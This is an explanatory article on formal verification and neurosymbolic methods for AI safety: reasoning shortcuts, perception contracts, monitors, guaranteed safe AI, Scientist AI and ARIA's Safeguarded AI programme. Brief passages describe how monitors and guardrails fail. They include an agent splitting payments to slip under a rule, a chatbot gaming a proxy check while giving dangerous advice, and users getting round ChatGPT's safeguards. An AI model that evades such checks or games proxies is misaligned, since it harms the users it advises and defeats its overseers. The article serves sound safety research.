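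The Prob-IRM system converts sensor reports into probabilities and samples several definite versions of each run. An inductive logic programming system then looks for a simple reward machine that fits most of the samples, giving less weight to unlikely ones. In the main tests, noise affected only the sensors for the first events of each task. Prob-IRM learned to fetch coffee, and to fetch coffee and mail, even when only 80% of the noisy sensors' reports were right. An earlier method that assumes perfect labels did well on these tasks without noise but much worse with it.

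With sensors that were 80% reliable, the agent did well when it had to visit up to three places in sequence, began to struggle at four and did very badly at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful run without a label error falls exponentially with the length of the task. In a test with trained classifiers as sensors, even an agent with a perfect handwritten reward machine fell short of the best performance.

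Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent knows for certain when it has succeeded or failed. It still treats repeated observations as new evidence, so an agent that stays beside the coffee machine for three steps becomes about 96% sure that it has coffee, when it should be only 65% sure. These experiments measure average reward, so they don't bound the chance of a serious mistake.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

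People can find ordinary label errors by comparing the labels with the truth, but they are less likely to look for errors when the system's final answers are all correct. A labeling function can assign wrong labels and still produce correct final answers when developers train it only on those answers, which they often do because labeling every symbol by hand is expensive.

Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule computes their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. During training, the network learns only whether the final answer was right. It could learn to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

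| Digits in the image | What the network reads | Answer from the reading | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the 0s and 1s are swapped, every answer is still correct even though every digit is misread. More data can't help, because the table already covers every case. If the rule were addition, the swap would give wrong answers, since two 0s read as 1s would add up to 2 instead of 0.

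*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut. The system gives accurate answers that obey the rules, but its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. In one of the paper's examples, a car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light, so a network that confuses the two still stops every time it should.

The confusion is harmless as long as the car uses only that rule. But suppose a developer reuses the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would drive on when there are pedestrians on the road. A proof that it always stops when the predicate "pedestrian" is true would be valid, but it would guarantee only that the ambulance stops at red lights.

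### How often shortcuts occur

Shortcuts are common in experiments. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system until they had 30 models of each kind that gave nearly perfect answers. One task was to decide whether the number of 1s among three symbols is odd. The networks received the correct symbols as input and only had to pass them on, yet all 90 models learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% of the models learned one, depending on the system. In both tasks, the training data covered every combination of symbols.

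The shortcuts disappeared when the researchers made the network process each symbol separately. In the addition task, this stops the network from exchanging the two digits, which would leave the sum unchanged. In the other task, a network that reads every symbol the same way can't swap 0 and 1, because swapping them in all three symbols changes the answer. With only two symbols, as in the table above, the swaps cancel out and the shortcut remains.

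Other remedies add information during training. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for DeepProbLog, one of the three systems. The digit experiment used only three pairs of digits and processed each digit separately.

| Task | What the network trained on | Score for answers | Score for symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Sums | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Digits | Products | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Digits | Sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |
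| Real driving scenes | Correct driving actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Real driving scenes | The same, with a penalty for overusing some symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Real driving scenes | Correct actions and labels for the symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The driving task has 21 predicates, such as "road clear". DeepProbLog guarantees that its actions obey the safety rules, but only relative to the predicate values it predicts from the scene. Without labels for the predicates, those predictions were poor, even though the actions were as accurate as in any other version. A developer who compared only action accuracy would have chosen one of the two versions with the worst predicate predictions.

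Labelling the symbols directly is the most reliable remedy, but ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination of symbols. Training on several tasks also works well if the right tasks exist. With digits, training on both sums and products leaves only one possible reading, whereas training on sums and on whether the first digit is larger can still leave a shortcut. Developers can check for remaining shortcuts before training. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows and a newer procedure that can certify that a task has none.

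If shortcuts remain, a system could at least flag the affected symbols as uncertain. One method trains 5 to 10 networks in a way that favors different shortcuts, and treats a symbol's meaning as uncertain where their outputs differ. A single network often can't represent this uncertainty. Given an image of 1 and 0, it should assign 50% each to the readings "1, 0" and "0, 1". But if it treats the digits as independent and gives each one a 50% chance of being 1, it also assigns 25% to "1, 1", which leads to the wrong answer. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) notes that neurosymbolic systems commonly assume independence because it simplifies their calculations.

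### Vision-language models as labelers

Vision-language models learn from huge numbers of captioned images. A developer can ask one whether a photo shows a pedestrian instead of training a new network to detect pedestrians. Using such a model should make shortcuts less likely, because it learned the word "pedestrian" from many captions rather than from a single rule about when to stop. Marconato and colleagues expect some benefit of this kind, since distinguishing basic properties such as colour and shape helps a model match images to captions.

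In two 2025 studies, general-purpose models got basic visual concepts wrong. In another study, language models wrote programs that gave accurate answers even though their symbols were badly grounded. Current models are much stronger and probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the risk bound depends on the error rate where the system will be used, and a developer can measure that only with correctly labelled images from there. A developer who uses a general-purpose model can avoid the cost of labelling training data but still needs labelled test data.

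### Contracts for perception

Nobody can define a correct reading of an image in terms of pixels, so a perception contract states only how wrong the reading may be. For the water tank, a contract might state that the reading is always within 2 litres of the true level. An engineer could then set the shield to block the valve from opening at any reading above 91 litres. The true level would be at most 93 litres whenever the valve opens, so the original argument that the tank cannot overflow would apply to the real tank.

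Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane-keeping cars and for aircraft. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) analyses an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. The method finds conditions under which each manoeuvre is safe, and can also find conditions that may break the guarantee, such as a low sun. A pilot or operator can act on that information more easily than on an average error rate.

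A fixed contract has to allow for the largest error anywhere in its range, which can make the controller too cautious. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead estimates the possible error from each reading. If a reading of 50 litres could be off by 1 litre and a reading of 90 by 4, the shield would prevent the valve from opening at a reading of 90, because the tank might hold 94.

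*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) applies the idea while the system is running. Its method works out which states are consistent with what the system observes, then chooses an action that accounts for the riskiest of them. If condensation on the glass means the tank could hold from 60 to 98 litres, the controller would treat it as holding 98 when deciding whether to open the valve.

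Contracts make the proof about the real world depend on a claim that people can test, but they don't prove that claim. According to the 2026 paper, researchers check whether a network keeps to its contract by comparing inputs and outputs, because the perception system is too complex to analyse fully. If 3,000 random test images reveal no breach, researchers can be 95% confident that the network breaks the contract on fewer than one image in 1,000. That upper limit is the same rate that made an error almost certain over 10,000 independent steps.

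### Verifying the network and the logic together

A verifier can also analyse the labeling network and the rules as one system. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems in which a network assigns probabilities to symbols and logic combines them. It checks whether small changes to an input can change the final answer.

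The paper proves that answering this exactly is even harder than verifying a network alone, because checking a single candidate counterexample can require summing the probabilities of an enormous number of symbol combinations. Its method therefore computes approximate bounds, as the fastest verifiers for ordinary networks do.

Bounds can pass through logic as well as through a network. Suppose a verifier has shown that, for every image close to a certain photo, the network's probability for "pedestrian" lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and its probability for "red light" between 0.1 and 0.3. If the two are independent, the probability that the car should stop is

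1 − (1 − pedestrian) × (1 − red light)

This probability lies between 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73 and 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93. If the car stops whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, no small change to the photo can make it drive on.

The formula gives the same result if the two predicates are swapped, so a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would pass the same test.

### Statistical guarantees and run-time monitors

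When nobody can prove that a labeling function is correct, developers can still measure its errors. A standard technique called conformal prediction turns these measurements into a margin of error that holds with a chosen probability. For the tank, an engineer could collect 999 images with known water levels, sort the network's errors by size and use the 990th smallest as the margin. The error on the next image will then be within the margin with a probability of at least 99%, regardless of how the network works.

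This guarantee assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the test images, so it no longer holds if someone moves the camera. It is also an average over conditions. If 95% of images are taken in daytime and their readings are always within the margin, the overall figure can be 99% even though one night-time reading in five is outside the margin. And 99% per reading is far too low for a system that takes thousands of readings, unless a single bad one does little harm.

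A run-time monitor checks for signs that the labels have become unreliable, such as disagreement between several networks or an image unlike any in the training data. If a monitor detected 90% of the foggy drives in the earlier example and stopped the car in time, the share of drives with undetected failures would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. A real monitor may achieve less if it tends to fail in the same cases as the detector. For example, several networks trained on the same clear-weather images might all wrongly label a foggy road as empty, so the monitor would find no disagreement between them.

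A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can often slow down and pull over, but an aircraft that loses sight of the runway just before touchdown has fewer options. If the tank's camera fails when the tank is half full, closing the valve prevents an overflow, but at the maximum outflow the tank will run dry 50 seconds later.

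## What proposals for guaranteed and auditable AI inherit

Several proposals for safe AI depend on formal rules, proofs or explicit models of the world. Few use differentiable logic, but they all need predicates with the right meaning, reasoning that covers every relevant case, some way to observe the world, and a result that people can check. They differ in how they divide this work among people, proof checkers and neural networks.

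### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The evidence can be a proof that the system cannot violate the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it will.

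They argue that tests alone can't provide guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The design avoids some of the problems of rule extraction. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, without a faithful set of rules to describe it. The world model can also be much simpler than the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well.

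Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model (0–5) | None (0), or a black-box simulator (1) | Learned causal models that people test against known ones (2) or audit in full (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws (4), or no model because the guarantee holds in every possible world (5) |
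| Specification (0–7) | None (0), human judges' intuitions (1), or plain language that a black-box AI interprets (2) | Handwritten rules for limited properties (3), logic with neural predicates (4), or AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties (6), or everything people want in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None (0), or tests of increasing thoroughness (1–5) | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever (6–7) | Known coverage after a finite time (8), a sound limit on the probability of failure (9), or the same with a proof short enough to read (10) |

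The proposals call for a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level for another, since even a perfect proof about a black-box simulator applies only to the simulator. The proposals also treat level 10 as unnecessary for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that no person could read. People therefore have to concentrate on the world model and the specification.

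A specification at level 4 is structured like the neurosymbolic driving systems described earlier, so its guarantee inherits the errors of the network that supplies the predicates. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying safety for the whole system instead. "The car never touches a person" is clear even though nobody can define a person in pixels. This makes the specification easier to write, but the verifier still has to account for how often the car fails to detect someone.

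### A power grid and a medical chatbot

Dalrymple also wrote the original plan for Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). His plan lists power grids among the possible early applications. He was looking for problems that experts already understand in principle, that aren't too sensitive to starting conditions, and that existing controllers handle well enough to serve as a baseline.

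Suppose a small grid expects demand of 100 MW over the next five minutes. The forecast may be wrong by up to 5 MW, and any one generator may fail. The largest generator produces 20 MW. If the controller keeps 130 MW available, at least 110 MW is left after a failure, which is enough for the highest possible demand of 105 MW. Checking this worst case covers every level of demand from 95 to 105 MW and the failure of any one generator, so the verifier doesn't need to list every combination the way ∂ILP does when it grounds a rule.

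This is conservative over-approximation. The model must include every event that can happen, though it may also include some that can't. Engineers already have the vocabulary for it, meters supply most of the facts, and a grid operator can review the assumptions in an afternoon.

The assumptions can still be wrong. If a storm disables two 20 MW generators together, only 90 MW is left and some customers lose power, even though the proof is correct. Planning for two failures would require keeping 145 MW available, which costs more. Grid models also go out of date, for example when households install solar panels. A real grid is also much harder to verify than this one. Ammann, who now directs the programme, doubts that anyone can find a direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable, and proposes learned certificates like the Lyapunov functions described earlier.

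Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is 90%. If ε is one in 100,000, it is 35%. As with detector errors, the real risk may be much lower, because many errors are harmless. The paper also suggests approving a system only for a limited time. If ε is one in 100,000, the guarantee for a single day is 99.7%. Daily approval improves the figure for the whole year only if engineers find and correct errors between approvals.

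Now suppose that a chatbot gives medical advice to the public. Dalrymple's plan includes a sample specification that puts a number on the do-nothing comparison described earlier:

P(someone is harmed who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

For a grid controller, this might be a sensible limit. But suppose the chatbot recommends a treatment to a million people, and the treatment seriously harms one in 100,000. The treatment will harm about ten people, so the chatbot will almost certainly break the rule, even if the treatment saves thousands of lives. A better specification would weigh harms against benefits, and people disagree about how to do that.

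The world model is a bigger obstacle, because the effect of advice depends on what the listener does with it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling unpredictable people as a set of possible behaviours and checking that the specification holds for each one. This works for a power grid, where the only customer behaviour that matters is how much power they draw. A chatbot's user could react to almost any answer by doing something dangerous, so a verifier that allowed for every reaction would block nearly everything. Engineers could leave out unlikely reactions so that more answers pass, but they would have to justify each omission.

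The paper itself uses harmful advice as an example of a property that is hard to specify. It considers requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. A proxy would be easier to check, such as requiring every answer to recommend seeing a doctor. The paper warns that proxies tend to fail once a system is optimised to satisfy them, and a chatbot could easily add that recommendation to dangerous advice.

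### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want to build the guarantee into computers and machines. Their proposal has three main elements:

- Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification.
- Provably compliant hardware refuses to run any other software.
- Provable contracts apply the same idea to physical actions. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would work only after secure hardware had checked a proof that the request was allowed.

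This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on the AI's motives. Tegmark and Omohundro describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. With provable contracts, the design software, computer chips, synthesiser and drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any of these points. The same barriers would apply to a stolen or open-source model.

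They expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and AI would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code. They see no reason for this to reduce performance, because they think neural networks are useful for learning the task but not needed for running the result. If they are right, the approach avoids the problem of faithful extraction, as crisp deployment does.

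There is little evidence yet that such a conversion can work for broad abilities. MIPS converted only about half of its small networks into correct programs. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark called its verified addition program a toy example. Nobody has written ordinary code that can hold a conversation as well as a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may have to reach human level before it can express all its knowledge as code, which some researchers think would be too late.

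Their predictions about proof have held up better. In 2023 they said the really hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. AI agents now do both for some kinds of software. They want people to remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI. Some of the specifications they propose are fairly simple, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. They put off how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct".

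They also argue that only proof can guarantee safety. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Real computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it.

This argument is sound for the formal description of a computer, but it doesn't imply that the proof is short enough for anyone to find, and it doesn't cover attacks that the description leaves out. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. To counter such attacks, Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to the hardware and adding sensors that erase secret keys when someone tampers with a device.

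The sensors then have to be right. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors as an open problem. Suppose a contract forbids a drone to fly near an airport. If someone sends the drone false satellite signals that put it 50 km away, the contract will permit the flight, and every proof will still be valid. The misread camera in the water tank example caused the same problem, but here someone causes the error on purpose.

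### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio proposes an AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes its two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine averages their predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simpler and fit the data better. The system could help scientists directly or act as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's plan would cause harm.

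Suppose two theories about a new pesticide fit the evidence equally well. One gives it a 20% chance of poisoning a river, and the other gives it no chance. The average is 10%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the pesticide. An ordinary neural network might settle on the theory that predicts no harm and approve the pesticide, because standard training doesn't penalise a network for ignoring an equally good explanation.

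The system's theories consist of statements in natural or formal language, so its vocabulary is unlimited and nobody has to list predicates or write rule templates in advance. But averaging over every possible theory is intractable, much as grounding every rule is, so a neural network has to approximate the result. The approximation should improve with more computing power, but computing power is always finite. By early 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions.

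*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system would handle claims in its sources. If a website claims that a herb cures cancer, the training data would record only that the website made this claim on a certain date. "The herb cures cancer" would be a separate statement, and the Predictor (the trained network) would estimate its probability. This is meant to stop the Predictor from repeating whatever people tend to write.

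This step does the job of a labeling function, and the proposal gives requirements for it but no finished algorithm. The proposal also acknowledges that the wording of a statement doesn't determine its meaning. A Predictor could learn to treat "this plan will harm someone" as "people would call this plan harmful". The two agree in most of the data, so the error would be hard to notice, like the reasoning shortcuts described earlier.

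The guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the system's answer. Suppose the Predictor estimates the probability of harm as 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it. The odds rise about tenfold, which increases their natural logarithm by about 2.3. If the limit on this increase is 1, the system withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous even behind such a guardrail. To cause a disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate the risk on many related questions in a coordinated way. They argue that such Predictors are rare and that training does not particularly favour them, because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. If, for example, a disaster required 50 particular mistakes and a random Predictor made each one independently with a probability of 1 in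 10, only one Predictor in 10⁵⁰ would be dangerous.

That figure holds only if errors are independent, and real networks often make many mistakes for the same reason. The proof doesn't assume independence in this simple form, but it does require coordinated errors to be rare. It also covers only dangers that arise from hidden goals, not deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. And it measures harm by what the data make it reasonable to expect, so an honest Predictor may approve a plan that triggers a hazard no source describes.

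People could audit some of the system's reasoning. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes relevant statements, such as the steps of an argument, and the Predictor averages over them to reach its answer. The explanation is therefore part of the calculation, unlike the rules that researchers extract from DRUM after training. But a neural network supplies the probability of each statement, and the explanation doesn't show how the network arrives at it.

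Scientist AI is the only one of these designs that could in principle assess ordinary medical advice, because it needs neither a fixed vocabulary nor a formal definition of every effect. The tradeoff is a much weaker guarantee than a proof about the advice would give. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

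### Rules around a language model

A less ambitious design keeps the language model as it is and checks its actions against rules. This works best when the actions have a fixed format. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills by sending a payee and an amount to a payment program. A rule can block any payment above £500 to a new payee, whatever the size of the language model. The payment program already defines the rule's vocabulary, and the checker gets the amount directly, without a neural network that might misread it.

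This rule would still let the agent pay £3,000 in six instalments of £500. To prevent that, the checker has to record payments and limit their total over time, much as the water tank's shield had to look several seconds ahead. Also, no rule about amounts can detect a fake invoice.

Checking free text is harder. A developer can write the rules in plain language and ask a second language model to apply them, which is level 2 on the specification scale of Dalrymple and colleagues. The developer can instead write the rules in logic and use a language model only to fill in the facts, which resembles level 4. AWS's cautious policy checker, described earlier, takes roughly this second approach.

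People can audit a guardrail of this kind if its rules are few and use familiar terms, and they can run it on past cases to see what it would have blocked. This audit doesn't cover the language model itself, and extracting rules from the model would have all the problems of fidelity and length described earlier.

The four designs therefore put the difficult work in different places:

| Design | Who supplies the vocabulary | What the reasoning must cover | What reads the world | What people can audit |
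| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Experts, with help from AI | Everything the world model allows, often through safe bounds | Instruments and sometimes neural networks | The world model and the specification |
| Provably safe systems | People, with help from AI | Every run of the code and every modelled attack on the hardware | Tamper-resistant sensors, which are still an open problem | The specification and the proof checker |
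| Scientist AI | Natural language | All plausible theories, which a neural network approximates | A process that turns sources into statements, with no finished algorithm yet | The statements used in an explanation, but not where their probabilities come from |
| Rules around a language model | Developers or the company | The actions and past events that the rules mention | Software for actions in a fixed format, neural networks for text | The rules, but not the language model |

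### The dispute over modelling the physical world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world won't be available in the near future. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check for bugs in its landing software but had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and computer and software faults account for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

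Supporters accept that a proof holds only relative to a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. That is a good reason to write the model down, but a formal model can still be inaccurate. Dickson overstates their position when he says they aim for failure rates of zero, because their definition accepts an upper bound on the probability of failure. His description better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who want to make dangerous actions provably impossible.

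The sharpest disagreement is over biology. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

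A commenter on Dickson's post called this a straw man, since supporters had proposed something much narrower, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That would be far easier to specify, because the machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. But a list doesn't cover a virus nobody has seen before. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a broader system that would judge the risk of any sequence, and Dickson's objection does apply to that one. A conservative version could reject every sequence not known to be safe, but would block a lot of legitimate research.

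Even a perfect model needs data on the current state of the world. Dickson cites a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. The need for such detail matters less for systems that a coarse model can describe safely. A grid operator, for example, needs to know total demand to within a few megawatts, but not how each household uses its power. Detail matters much more for a chatbot that might persuade someone to harm themselves, because a coarse model of the user would have to allow for almost any reaction.

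Supporters also expect AI to build the models. Dickson thought in 2024 that AI would help a great deal with proofs, but would not help enough with modelling until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. AI has since transformed proof writing, as he expected, but there is less evidence about how well it can model the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. That seems right, but such an AI would only need to predict accurately how its own plan would unfold, whereas a safety model has to cover everything that might go wrong. People might also be unable to audit the model inside such an AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or readability.

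Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them. A factory could have added a back door, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer that runs it. Ammann also treats this as an open problem, and hopes to adapt existing methods, such as secure computing hardware and supply-chain security, but writes that this will take further work.

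### How ARIA's programme changed

Dalrymple's original plan for Safeguarded AI, from early 2024, was the most serious attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. He called the system a gatekeeper, and it would have worked as follows:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the situation and a safety specification.
2. People review every change to either one, as programmers review changes to code.
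3. Developers train an AI controller for the task in a way that makes it easier to verify.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
5. The controller goes into use only if a verified proof checker accepts the proof.

Dalrymple thought that no fixed vocabulary could describe the world well enough. He wanted a general mathematical language in which experts from different fields could define their own concepts and connect their models. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a model of the power grid.

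The programme aimed to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple also hoped it would help persuade companies and governments to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. In his simplified model of their incentives, they could plausibly agree to this if the transition took less than 15 years and the safe systems earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would earn in the meantime.

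In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, shortly before applications for its main funding closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Ordinary AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills without a special project. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

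ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. According to the programme's web page, it did so because the original plan had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and rapid progress had disproved this. In the interview, Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. It would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

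In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore turned to making society more resilient to AI that nobody has proved safe. Neither reason was a failure of formal methods, which if anything had become a better investment because AI had become so good at using them.

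But the changes also mean ARIA has not yet tested the hardest part of the original idea. Cybersecurity suits formal methods unusually well because memory addresses, passwords and network messages are already digital, so no neural network has to recognise them, and people can define many of the security properties exactly. An earlier US military programme had already shown that verified software could withstand determined attacks, even on a helicopter with people on board. A verified firewall would be valuable, but its success would show little about whether anyone can model a hospital or an economy well enough to guarantee safety there.

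Some of the physical work continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices. The programme ends in late 2027, and she has not decided whether AI will have advanced enough by then to justify another round of funding for applications.
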